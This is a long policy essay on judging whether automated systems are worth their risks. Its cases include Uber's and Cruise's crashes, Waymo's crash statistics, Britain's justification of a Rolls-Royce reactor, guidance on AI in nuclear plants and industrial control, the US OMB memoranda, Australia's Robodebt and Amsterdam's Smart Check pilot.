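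The operator was the only safeguard left. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one some months earlier, although people are bad at watching a machine they rarely have to correct. This operator was streaming a television programme on a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

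As with the 737 MAX, the design was safe only if a person responded correctly, and the company had not checked how likely that was. The one-second delay may have been a reasonable way to handle false alarms in a car with two alert operators and working emergency brakes, but Uber removed those safeguards without assessing the remaining risk. Arizona's oversight did not make up for this, and the NTSB criticised it too. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving business.

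### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. In early 2023 it announced that the taxis had been in fewer collisions in their first million miles than human drivers would have been. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

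Getting out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision, but the car had misclassified this collision and did not detect that someone was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they responded after a crash. If Cruise had counted only crashes that its cars started, its record might have omitted this one, even though the car alone caused the dragging. Koopman and Widen ask developers to analyse what could go wrong after an emergency stop as well as before it.

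Cruise's handling of the regulators did it at least as much damage. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. But its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Two months later it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

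General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, despite the service's good crash rate. Regulators who allow a car onto the road with limited evidence depend on the company to tell them what happens next. Once they could no longer trust Cruise's reports, they had little reason to trust its statistics.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has far more driverless experience than Uber or Cruise ever had, and has published much more evidence. Its main peer-reviewed comparison, written by Waymo employees, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. For each of 11 crash types, it compares Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million miles with a human rate based on police reports and mileage from the same areas.

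The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of insurance claims. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund, provided more independent evidence. *Rise of the machines* compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. EVwire reports that Waymo's own latest figures run to March 2026.

| Comparison | Waymo miles | Difference from human drivers |
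|---|---|---|
| Waymo's journal paper | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer injuring pedestrians, 82% fewer injuring cyclists |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo's update | 220 million | 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 82% fewer with any injury |

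The IIHS researchers read the descriptions in 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. About 22 per cent of the crashes met that standard, and the car was driving itself in two-thirds of those, so the comparison uses only about 100 crashes. The data on human drivers cover 222 billion miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

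This method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people don't report every crash they should. The bias may also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that differences in police reporting may explain the gap. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small (AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*).

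The evidence answers several of the objections, at least for this company. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen along with the total, so the cars don't seem to be protecting passengers at the expense of people outside. Better vehicles don't explain the result, since the insurance study found reductions nearly as large when it compared the cars with people driving recent models. Injury crashes fell by 81 per cent, and if fatal crashes had fallen as much, the cars would just meet the French standard of one-fifth of the average rate.

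Waymo's results also weaken the case for releasing cars that are barely better than human drivers. Waymo achieved reductions of this size while operating in a few cities and doing a small share of the country's driving, which suggests that a developer can improve on human drivers by well over 10 per cent before selling to everyone. The results don't refute Kalra and Groves, because their estimate depends mainly on how soon most people use such cars.

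Waymo's cars have still driven too little to establish an effect on deaths. At one death per 74 million miles, average American drivers would have about three deaths in 220 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average would have none about 5 per cent of the time, and two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time. The national average includes rural roads and motorways, so the expected three deaths is a rough figure. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, and in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Serious injuries are much more informative. Waymo's update implies about three crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had about 48, and chance can't explain a gap that large. Deaths may well have fallen too, but a rare fault that affected many cars at once could kill people without first showing up in the injury figures.

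A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles the cars drive and what kind of travel they replace. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers. Even if that meant 15 per cent more miles for the same trips, a 68 per cent reduction per mile would still be a 63 per cent reduction per trip. But drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders, according to the analyst Todd Litman, so a taxi that cut the risk of driving by 80 per cent would still be twice as dangerous as a bus or train. A city that expects robotaxis to draw people off its buses needs to include that added risk in its justification.

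### What crash rates miss

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo reported no injuries, so these incidents didn't affect its crash rate, but they endangered children, the same group at risk in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical example. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and left many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Human drivers would have been unlikely to all stop at once.

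IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" and says that the federal system for monitoring them needs improvement. Better crash reports would help, but regulators also need records of traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles, because these can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. The car may well have reacted faster than any person could, but a careful driver might have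 slowed down before the child appeared, and Waymo's comparison starts too late to test that.

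## Nuclear power and industrial control

Under British radiation law, a minister must decide that the benefits of a new use of radiation outweigh the harm to health before anyone may introduce it. Aviation and road regulators, by contrast, mostly let the manufacturer decide whether a new system is worth having.

The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations many countries write into law. A practice must first do more good than harm, which the ICRP calls justification. The operator must then keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a requirement closely related to ALARP, and nobody's dose may exceed a fixed limit. Without the first requirement, a source of radiation with no benefit could be allowed simply because it was weak. Britain bans the deliberate addition of radioactive substances to toys and jewellery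 outright.

### How Britain justifies a new reactor

*The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* apply the principle to each "class or type of practice", such as generating power with a particular design of reactor. A class is justified if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the health detriment, meaning the loss of length and quality of life from exposure.

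Anyone may apply for a justification decision. For reactors, the applicant is often the Nuclear Industry Association, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*. The applicant has to set out the economic, social, environmental and safety effects, including those of waste and decommissioning. But the official guidance, BEIS's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), does not require a comparison with other ways of getting the same benefit.

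The person who decides must be "functionally separate" from anyone promoting or using the practice. For nuclear power, this has been the environment secretary since 2020. The minister must consult the safety and environmental regulators, and may attach conditions or hold a public inquiry. A decision in favour takes effect only through regulations that Parliament approves. BEIS acknowledges that weighing benefits against harms will usually be subjective, since the benefits may be almost entirely economic and the harms entirely radiological.

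After a positive decision, the developer still needs planning permission, environmental permits and a nuclear site licence to build a reactor. The regulators responsible for these approvals deal with the particular site and the detailed safety case. BEIS therefore advises developers to apply for justification early, before they spend much money.

The minister must also consider reviewing the decision if important new evidence appears, including evidence about rival technologies with the same objective. The minister can therefore reopen the decision because of an alternative that the applicant never had to mention.

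### The Rolls-Royce decision

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association applied for a decision on the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt small modular reactor that the company wants to build in a standard, repeatable way. The UK environment secretary approved it in March 2026 and gave the reasons in *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*.

The main benefits were steady low-carbon electricity, energy security and jobs. The application cited an estimate that nuclear power emits 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle. Against these benefits, the most exposed member of the public should get less than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year from the reactor. The average person in Britain already gets about 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources.

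The 0.3 figure is a ceiling for new nuclear sites, not a predicted dose. Nobody could calculate the final doses because Rolls-Royce had not finished the design, so the applicant assumed the highest dose the rules would allow. Assuming the maximum is a reasonable way to decide early, because regulators can later refuse a design that exceeds it.

Other gaps are harder to excuse. The minister could not determine what the electricity would cost, yet concluded that the social and economic benefits outweighed the public funding required. The health effects of an accident also could not be fully quantified. The decision cites a study that put the cost of a large nuclear accident in Britain at tens of billions of pounds, and relies on the design and the regulators to keep such an accident very unlikely.

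The decision also came late, although it is supposed to be an early step. The government had already chosen Rolls-Royce as its preferred partner in June 2025 and allocated £2.6 billion to the contract and the wider programme, according to the UK government's *Great British Energy Nuclear and Rolls-Royce SMR sign contract*. The environment secretary was separate from the energy department, as the law requires, but a refusal would have wrecked one of the same government's flagship projects.

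The public had little say in weighing the benefits against the risks. The consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses, but the government asked only whether the class was new, whether its definition was suitable and whether the application contained enough information. It had expected to consult again on the proposed decision, but dropped the plan because it considered the evidence so strong that more consultation would serve no useful purpose. Dorfman (2010) had called for an independent inquiry into an earlier generation of proposed reactors, arguing that the decision needed public trust. A full inquiry may be excessive for a design so similar to existing reactors, but a second consultation would have tested the argument with little effort.

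In November 2025, while that consultation was open, a government-commissioned review proposed treating planning permission, a site licence or the second stage of the regulators' design assessment as proof of justification. Truman reports in *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* that the government replied on the day it announced the Rolls-Royce decision. It agreed with the aim and plans a single application for all light water reactors, a category that includes the Rolls-Royce design. This makes sense for reactors with similar benefits and harms, but treating a site licence as proof of benefit makes less sense, because a reactor can be safe enough to license even if its benefits don't justify building it.

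### An equivalent step for AI

A similar step for AI would have an independent body decide whether a type of use was worthwhile before companies spent much on products. One such use might be software that predicts deterioration in adults on general wards and alerts staff. Applicants would have to weigh false alarms, monitoring and lost skills against the benefits, as reactor applicants must do with waste. The body could attach conditions, such as keeping the conventional score as a backup, and could reopen the decision in light of new trial results.

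This would work best for refusals. Just as regulators don't need to examine each radioactive toy, they wouldn't need to test each product that claims to detect criminality from a face.

Approving AI tools by class would be harder. Radiation law can approve a class of practices because its members have broadly similar benefits and harms. Ward tools with the same purpose can differ far more than reactors of the same design, which produce the same electricity from the same fuel. In the Yale comparison, one AI score did better than the conventional score and another did worse. A single decision covering both would probably be wrong about one of them. An update could also make a good tool worse after approval.

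The body could define the class as one version of one product, but that would be ordinary product approval, and the body would have to repeat it for each major update.

The reactor decision also depends on later regulators enforcing the dose limit. AI has no common unit of harm like the millisievert, and many uses have no licensing stage. An approval of ward tools might assume that they cause staff to overlook fewer than five patients per 1,000. Someone would then have to check that rate in each hospital. Otherwise, hospitals might treat the approval as evidence about a product that no one had examined.

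### AI inside nuclear plants

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. This was the first time that regulators from different countries had worked together on principles for nuclear AI, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024). The principles are not binding, and each regulator will still make its own assessments.

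The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions, according to how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts:

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three, such as a tool that helps engineers maintain safety systems | Region four, such as software that controls or protects the reactor |

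Even a use in the upper row can affect safety indirectly. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine, which is not a reactor safety system, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which may force the reactor to shut down too. Suppose this raises the number of emergency shutdowns from one a year to two, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts. The expected rate of failed shutdowns would double, from one in 100,000 years to one in 50,000, although the AI has no connection to the reactor.

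The regulators want operators to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse more of the ways a simpler system might fail. They warn that "AI may not be the appropriate solution" where it would complicate a straightforward system. They add that the consequences of failure in some uses may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

They see a better case for using AI in a glove box, a sealed cabinet where workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. Having an AI system do the work would reduce people's radiation dose, and the risk of damage to the cabinet might be negligible by comparison.

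An operator probably can't prove such a claim in most cases, because the regulators also say that no method exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail. Testing alone can't give much assurance either. The operator can instead assume that the AI will fail and make the failure tolerable. If a conventional device keeps a robot arm from pressing hard enough to break the cabinet, the worst result may be that work stops, and the exact failure rate matters much less. The operator should still compare the AI with an arm that a person controls remotely, which might reduce the dose just as much.

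Human checking is a weaker safeguard for a neural network than for a reactor's present instruments. Operators can memorise the logic behind those instruments and usually notice when one goes wrong. They can't do this with a neural network, so regulators worry that staff will either distrust it or stop checking it.

In 2024 the regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety and security as limited, with much of the work still at the research stage. They thought agreed standards for nuclear AI were unlikely in the near future. That September the American regulator, the NRC, held a workshop to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications (*Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). Until there are specific standards, a company that wants an AI adviser in a control room has to start from the existing standards for control rooms and software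 and work out what they don't cover.

### AI in power, water and factories

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumping water at a waterworks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice on using AI in these systems.

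CISA advises owners to ask whether AI is the most suitable technology, and whether an established one would meet the need, before they pursue anything more complex. They should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, including the extra equipment and defences AI would require and whether the organisation can maintain the system. It is a pity that this advice is only voluntary, because neither British radiation law nor the aviation rules require such a comparison.

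The agencies' own example does not follow the advice well. An imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets useful targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. But the assessment considers no other technology, and the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A failure that the AI missed could do more harm, especially if staff relied on its predictions.

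A waterworks shows what the missing comparison might look like. Suppose its pumps break down four times a year, at a cost of £20,000 each time. The company could install simple alarms that sound when a pump vibrates too much, or buy an AI system that predicts failures. The yearly costs below include needless inspections:

| | Breakdowns prevented | Saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
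| Vibration alarms | 2 | £40,000 | £5,000 | £35,000 |
| AI prediction | 3 | £60,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

The AI looks like a good purchase compared with doing nothing, but it prevents just one more breakdown than the alarms and costs £25,000 more. It is therefore worth buying instead of the alarms only if a breakdown costs more than £25,000, which it might if the pumps supplied a hospital.

The risk from this system is fairly easy to limit because the AI only reads data. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network so that the AI has no permanent access to it. If the AI misses a worn bearing, the pump's ordinary cut-out can still stop the motor. The risk increases if the company cancels inspections because the AI detects no problems, as in the turbine example.

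When an AI system controls the pumps directly, however, its risks can outweigh its benefits. Suppose the company spends £400,000 a year on electricity for the pumps. A fixed schedule that runs them when power is cheap would save 7 per cent, and an AI system that sets their speed would save 10 per cent, or £12,000 a year more. If the AI also caused a £1 million flood once in 50 years by overfilling a tank, the average loss would be £20,000 a year, more than the added saving. By the rule of three, the company would need 150 years of operation without a flood to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 50 years.

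CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. Involving a person helps only if they have time to act. For example, a tank with room for another 60 cubic metres that gains two a minute will overflow in half an hour. An operator who checked the screen once an hour would be too late about half the time.

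A float switch that turns off the pump when the tank is full would be a better safeguard. If it failed once in every 100 times it was needed, the average loss from floods would fall from £20,000 a year to £200. But the switch has to be independent of the AI. If both relied on the same level sensor, or if an attacker could change the switch's settings through the AI, a single fault or attack could disable both.

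With a separate switch, the AI might be worth having if its extra cost over the fixed schedule were less than about £11,800 a year. The company would have to keep the schedule ready anyway, since CISA recommends returning to a system without AI when performance falls below a set level. The schedule alone provides £28,000 of the £40,000 saving, so the company could start with the schedule and then see whether the remaining £12,000 is worth pursuing.

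## Public agencies: impact assessments and failed programmes

US federal agencies must compare an AI system with how they already work before they use it for anything that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Owners of power stations and waterworks are only advised to make a similar comparison. The federal requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the government. The Biden administration's version was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

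### Two memoranda, clause by clause

M-24-10 required agencies to document an AI system's expected benefits and potential risks, and stated that they "should" not use the system if the benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". The word "should" left some room for exceptions. But the memorandum also stated that a reviewer who had not helped develop the system "must" make sure that its benefits outweighed its risks.

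M-25-21 has no such rule, although it still asks for most of the evidence an agency would need to apply one:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Metrics, or an analysis showing that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | Metrics or analysis, compared with existing agency processes |
| Weighing | Don't use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | No rule, but the assessment covers the effects of using or not using AI |
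| Testing | Show that the AI will deliver its benefits in realistic conditions, or don't use it | Test before deployment, identify expected benefits and plan how to reduce risks |
| Independent review | Confirm that benefits outweigh risks | Identify concerns or gaps |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Appeals | Human review and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
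| Public involvement | Consult affected communities, and don't use AI that would do more harm than good | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice and opt-out | Tell people about AI-based decisions against them, and offer a human alternative where practicable | No longer required |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination and other harmful disparities | Look for breaches of civil-rights law and respond to them |

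M-24-10's duties on appeals, public involvement, opt-outs and discrimination applied only to AI that affected people's rights, not to AI that affected only their safety.

M-25-21 also usefully requires the agency to summarise the system's costs and expected savings, and a named person to sign to accept the risk after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. The clause on "using or not using AI" also helps, because keeping the present process can hurt people too, as with the buses that were more dangerous than the driverless shuttles.

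Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, are struck mainly by how much the two documents have in common. Under both, an agency has to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The new text is about a third shorter, and they find it hard to tell whether OMB cut some of the detail about benefits to change what agencies do or just to save words. (Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to the first memorandum.)

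OMB's intention matters less for the weighing rule, because no other clause in M-25-21 requires agencies to weigh benefits against risks. An agency must still stop using AI if it can't properly reduce the risks, but that test leaves out the benefits. A ward tool with few false alarms and no effect on patients could pass it. The official who accepts the risk would have a document showing that the tool was no better than the old score, but M-25-21 would not require the official to refuse.

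### Which systems count

The minimum practices apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include traffic control, the detection of benefit fraud, and patient diagnosis and risk assessment. The ward tool would be presumed high-impact if a veterans' hospital used it. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

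Agencies often argue that a person makes the final decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the office reasoned that an AI system's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job.

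The personnel office's argument is reasonable if the review is independent, but automation bias makes that hard to assume. The argument is also weak for systems that decide who gets attention. A nurse who examines a patient after an alert can reach an independent judgment, but a low score may be the only reason a patient is not examined. M-25-21 covers this kind of risk by including cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action".

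The argument also assumes that the agency has enough reviewers. Will reported that a technology official at the Department of Agriculture called human oversight "untenable" after staff reductions (*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, October 2026).

### Pilots and waivers

Pilots of high-impact AI are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. M-24-10 had narrower exclusions, for evaluating a product before buying it and for testing under controlled conditions.

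Some exemption makes sense, since an agency can't have all the evidence from a pilot before running it. But OMB doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last. A patient the ward tool misses during a pilot is harmed as much as one it misses later, so a hospital that used the exemption would still need the safeguards and stopping rules described earlier.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system on the grounds that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The second ground is broad, so the published summary is the main protection against misuse.

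### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes their replies and updated inventories.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied.

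Other agencies reclassified some AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant is very different from a medical device. The Environmental Protection Agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. NASA said that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

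The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Health and Human Services had listed nearly 450 uses of AI but classed only two as high-impact, both still in development, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Veterans Affairs classed 59 per cent of its uses as high-impact. The two departments do different work, but their risks are unlikely to differ that much.

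According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classified 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Among the uses that researchers could match between years, agencies had removed 32 from the stricter category since 2024 and added eight. Agencies justified more than half of the removals by saying that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The memorandum's wording is "a principal basis", which is a lower bar for inclusion because a decision can have several.

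Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing fields. But its immigration enforcement agency had moved a tool for tracking licence plates back to "pilot" and deleted the entries about safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool without giving a reason and also deleted its risk information. The department retired some high-impact tools, including a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water and a score that estimated whether immigrants would abscond.

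Officials still disagree about which AI systems are high-impact. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, while managers said it wasn't, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted the recommendation to develop a better process for deciding such cases.

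Even a complete entry gives little evidence of whether a system is worth having. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine risk-management fields for deployed high-impact AI, seven of them multiple-choice. One field records whether the agency has tested the system, but none records the results. Agencies describe expected benefits in a separate field, and according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), inventory descriptions are typically a single sentence. The record for Veterans Affairs therefore shows that the department did the paperwork for 90 systems, more than most agencies did, but not how many of those systems help patients.

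### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment converts answers to a questionnaire into a risk score. The questions include what the system decides and how easily staff can reverse a decision. Friedler and Selbst explain that the score puts the system in one of four levels, and that higher levels bring stricter rules, including those on peer review and human oversight. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system at the two lowest levels. A system at the third level needs approval from the head of the department, and one at the fourth needs approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB.

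Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can check the answers. The directive that requires them dates from 2019, and older systems had until June 2026 to meet its latest version. Good safeguards can lower a system's score, which gives departments a reason to add them. But a lower score can also move the system down a level, where someone less senior can approve it. The score measures only risk, so a system with little benefit can still score low and be approved easily.

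The EU AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI in the Act's listed fields. They will have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect and how it could harm them. They will also have to say who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This duty was postponed, along with other rules, from August 2026 to December 2027. They won't have to show that the system brings a benefit or that a simpler method would do worse.

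### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning. M-25-21 would not have covered it, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Canada's directive covers such systems, which seems wiser because a simple formula can do enormous damage when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people.

The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. That year's budget forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures that included the scheme. Software compared what people had told the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If a person didn't explain a difference, the software could spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

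Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record would show A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the calculation would be:

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The person would owe nothing, but would get a demand for A$5,850 and have to find old payslips to disprove it.

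In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 didn't explain the averaging and said no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts calculated this way, but the government did not appeal or change the method. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

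By then the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission's witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission had estimated the scheme's savings at about A$406 million and its costs at about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The 2025 settlement brings the loss to more than A$1 billion.

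The forecast counted debts as savings although no one had established that people owed them. The department could have tested this cheaply by calculating the debt both ways in a few hundred cases with full payslips and comparing the results. An impact assessment might have prompted such a test, but it would not necessarily have stopped the scheme, because officials already had the legal advice and left it out of the case they put to ministers. The independent reviewer would have needed to see that advice and send it directly to whoever made the decision.

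### Smart Check

Amsterdam was much more careful with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that screened new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that contained errors or fraud. A caseworker would still examine each flagged application, and the model could not refuse anyone benefits.

The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data until most of the difference disappeared. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

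In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications over three months. In 2025, journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of the results. The model didn't reduce the number of investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying the applications that needed one. It was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city cancelled the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. Unlike most AI systems publicly known to have been abandoned, Smart Check never went into full use.

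Some critics see the pilot as evidence that developers can't make such a model fair, because removing bias in the training data doesn't guarantee fairness for the next group of applicants. The welfare recipients' council had a more basic objection, that the city should not treat people who ask for help as suspects. Supporters answer that caseworkers have biases too, and that a model's errors are at least easier to measure and correct.

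The pilot was too small to settle the argument about fairness, and one pilot of one model is weak evidence that no fair model is possible. If half the applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of each group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three percentage points. A gap that reverses between the tests and the pilot could reflect a real change in the applicants, but some of it could be noise.

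The city could cancel Smart Check without settling that argument. The system was meant to make investigations fewer and better targeted, but the pilot found neither improvement, so there was no measured benefit to weigh against any risk of unfair treatment. The welfare recipients' objection would have mattered more if the model had worked, because the city would then have had to decide whether better targeting justified scoring every applicant.

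Cancelling the model also didn't make the old process fair. Caseworkers again decide which applications to investigate. The city could check their decisions for the same differences between men and women and between Dutch nationals and migrants, and use the results as a proper baseline for any future model.
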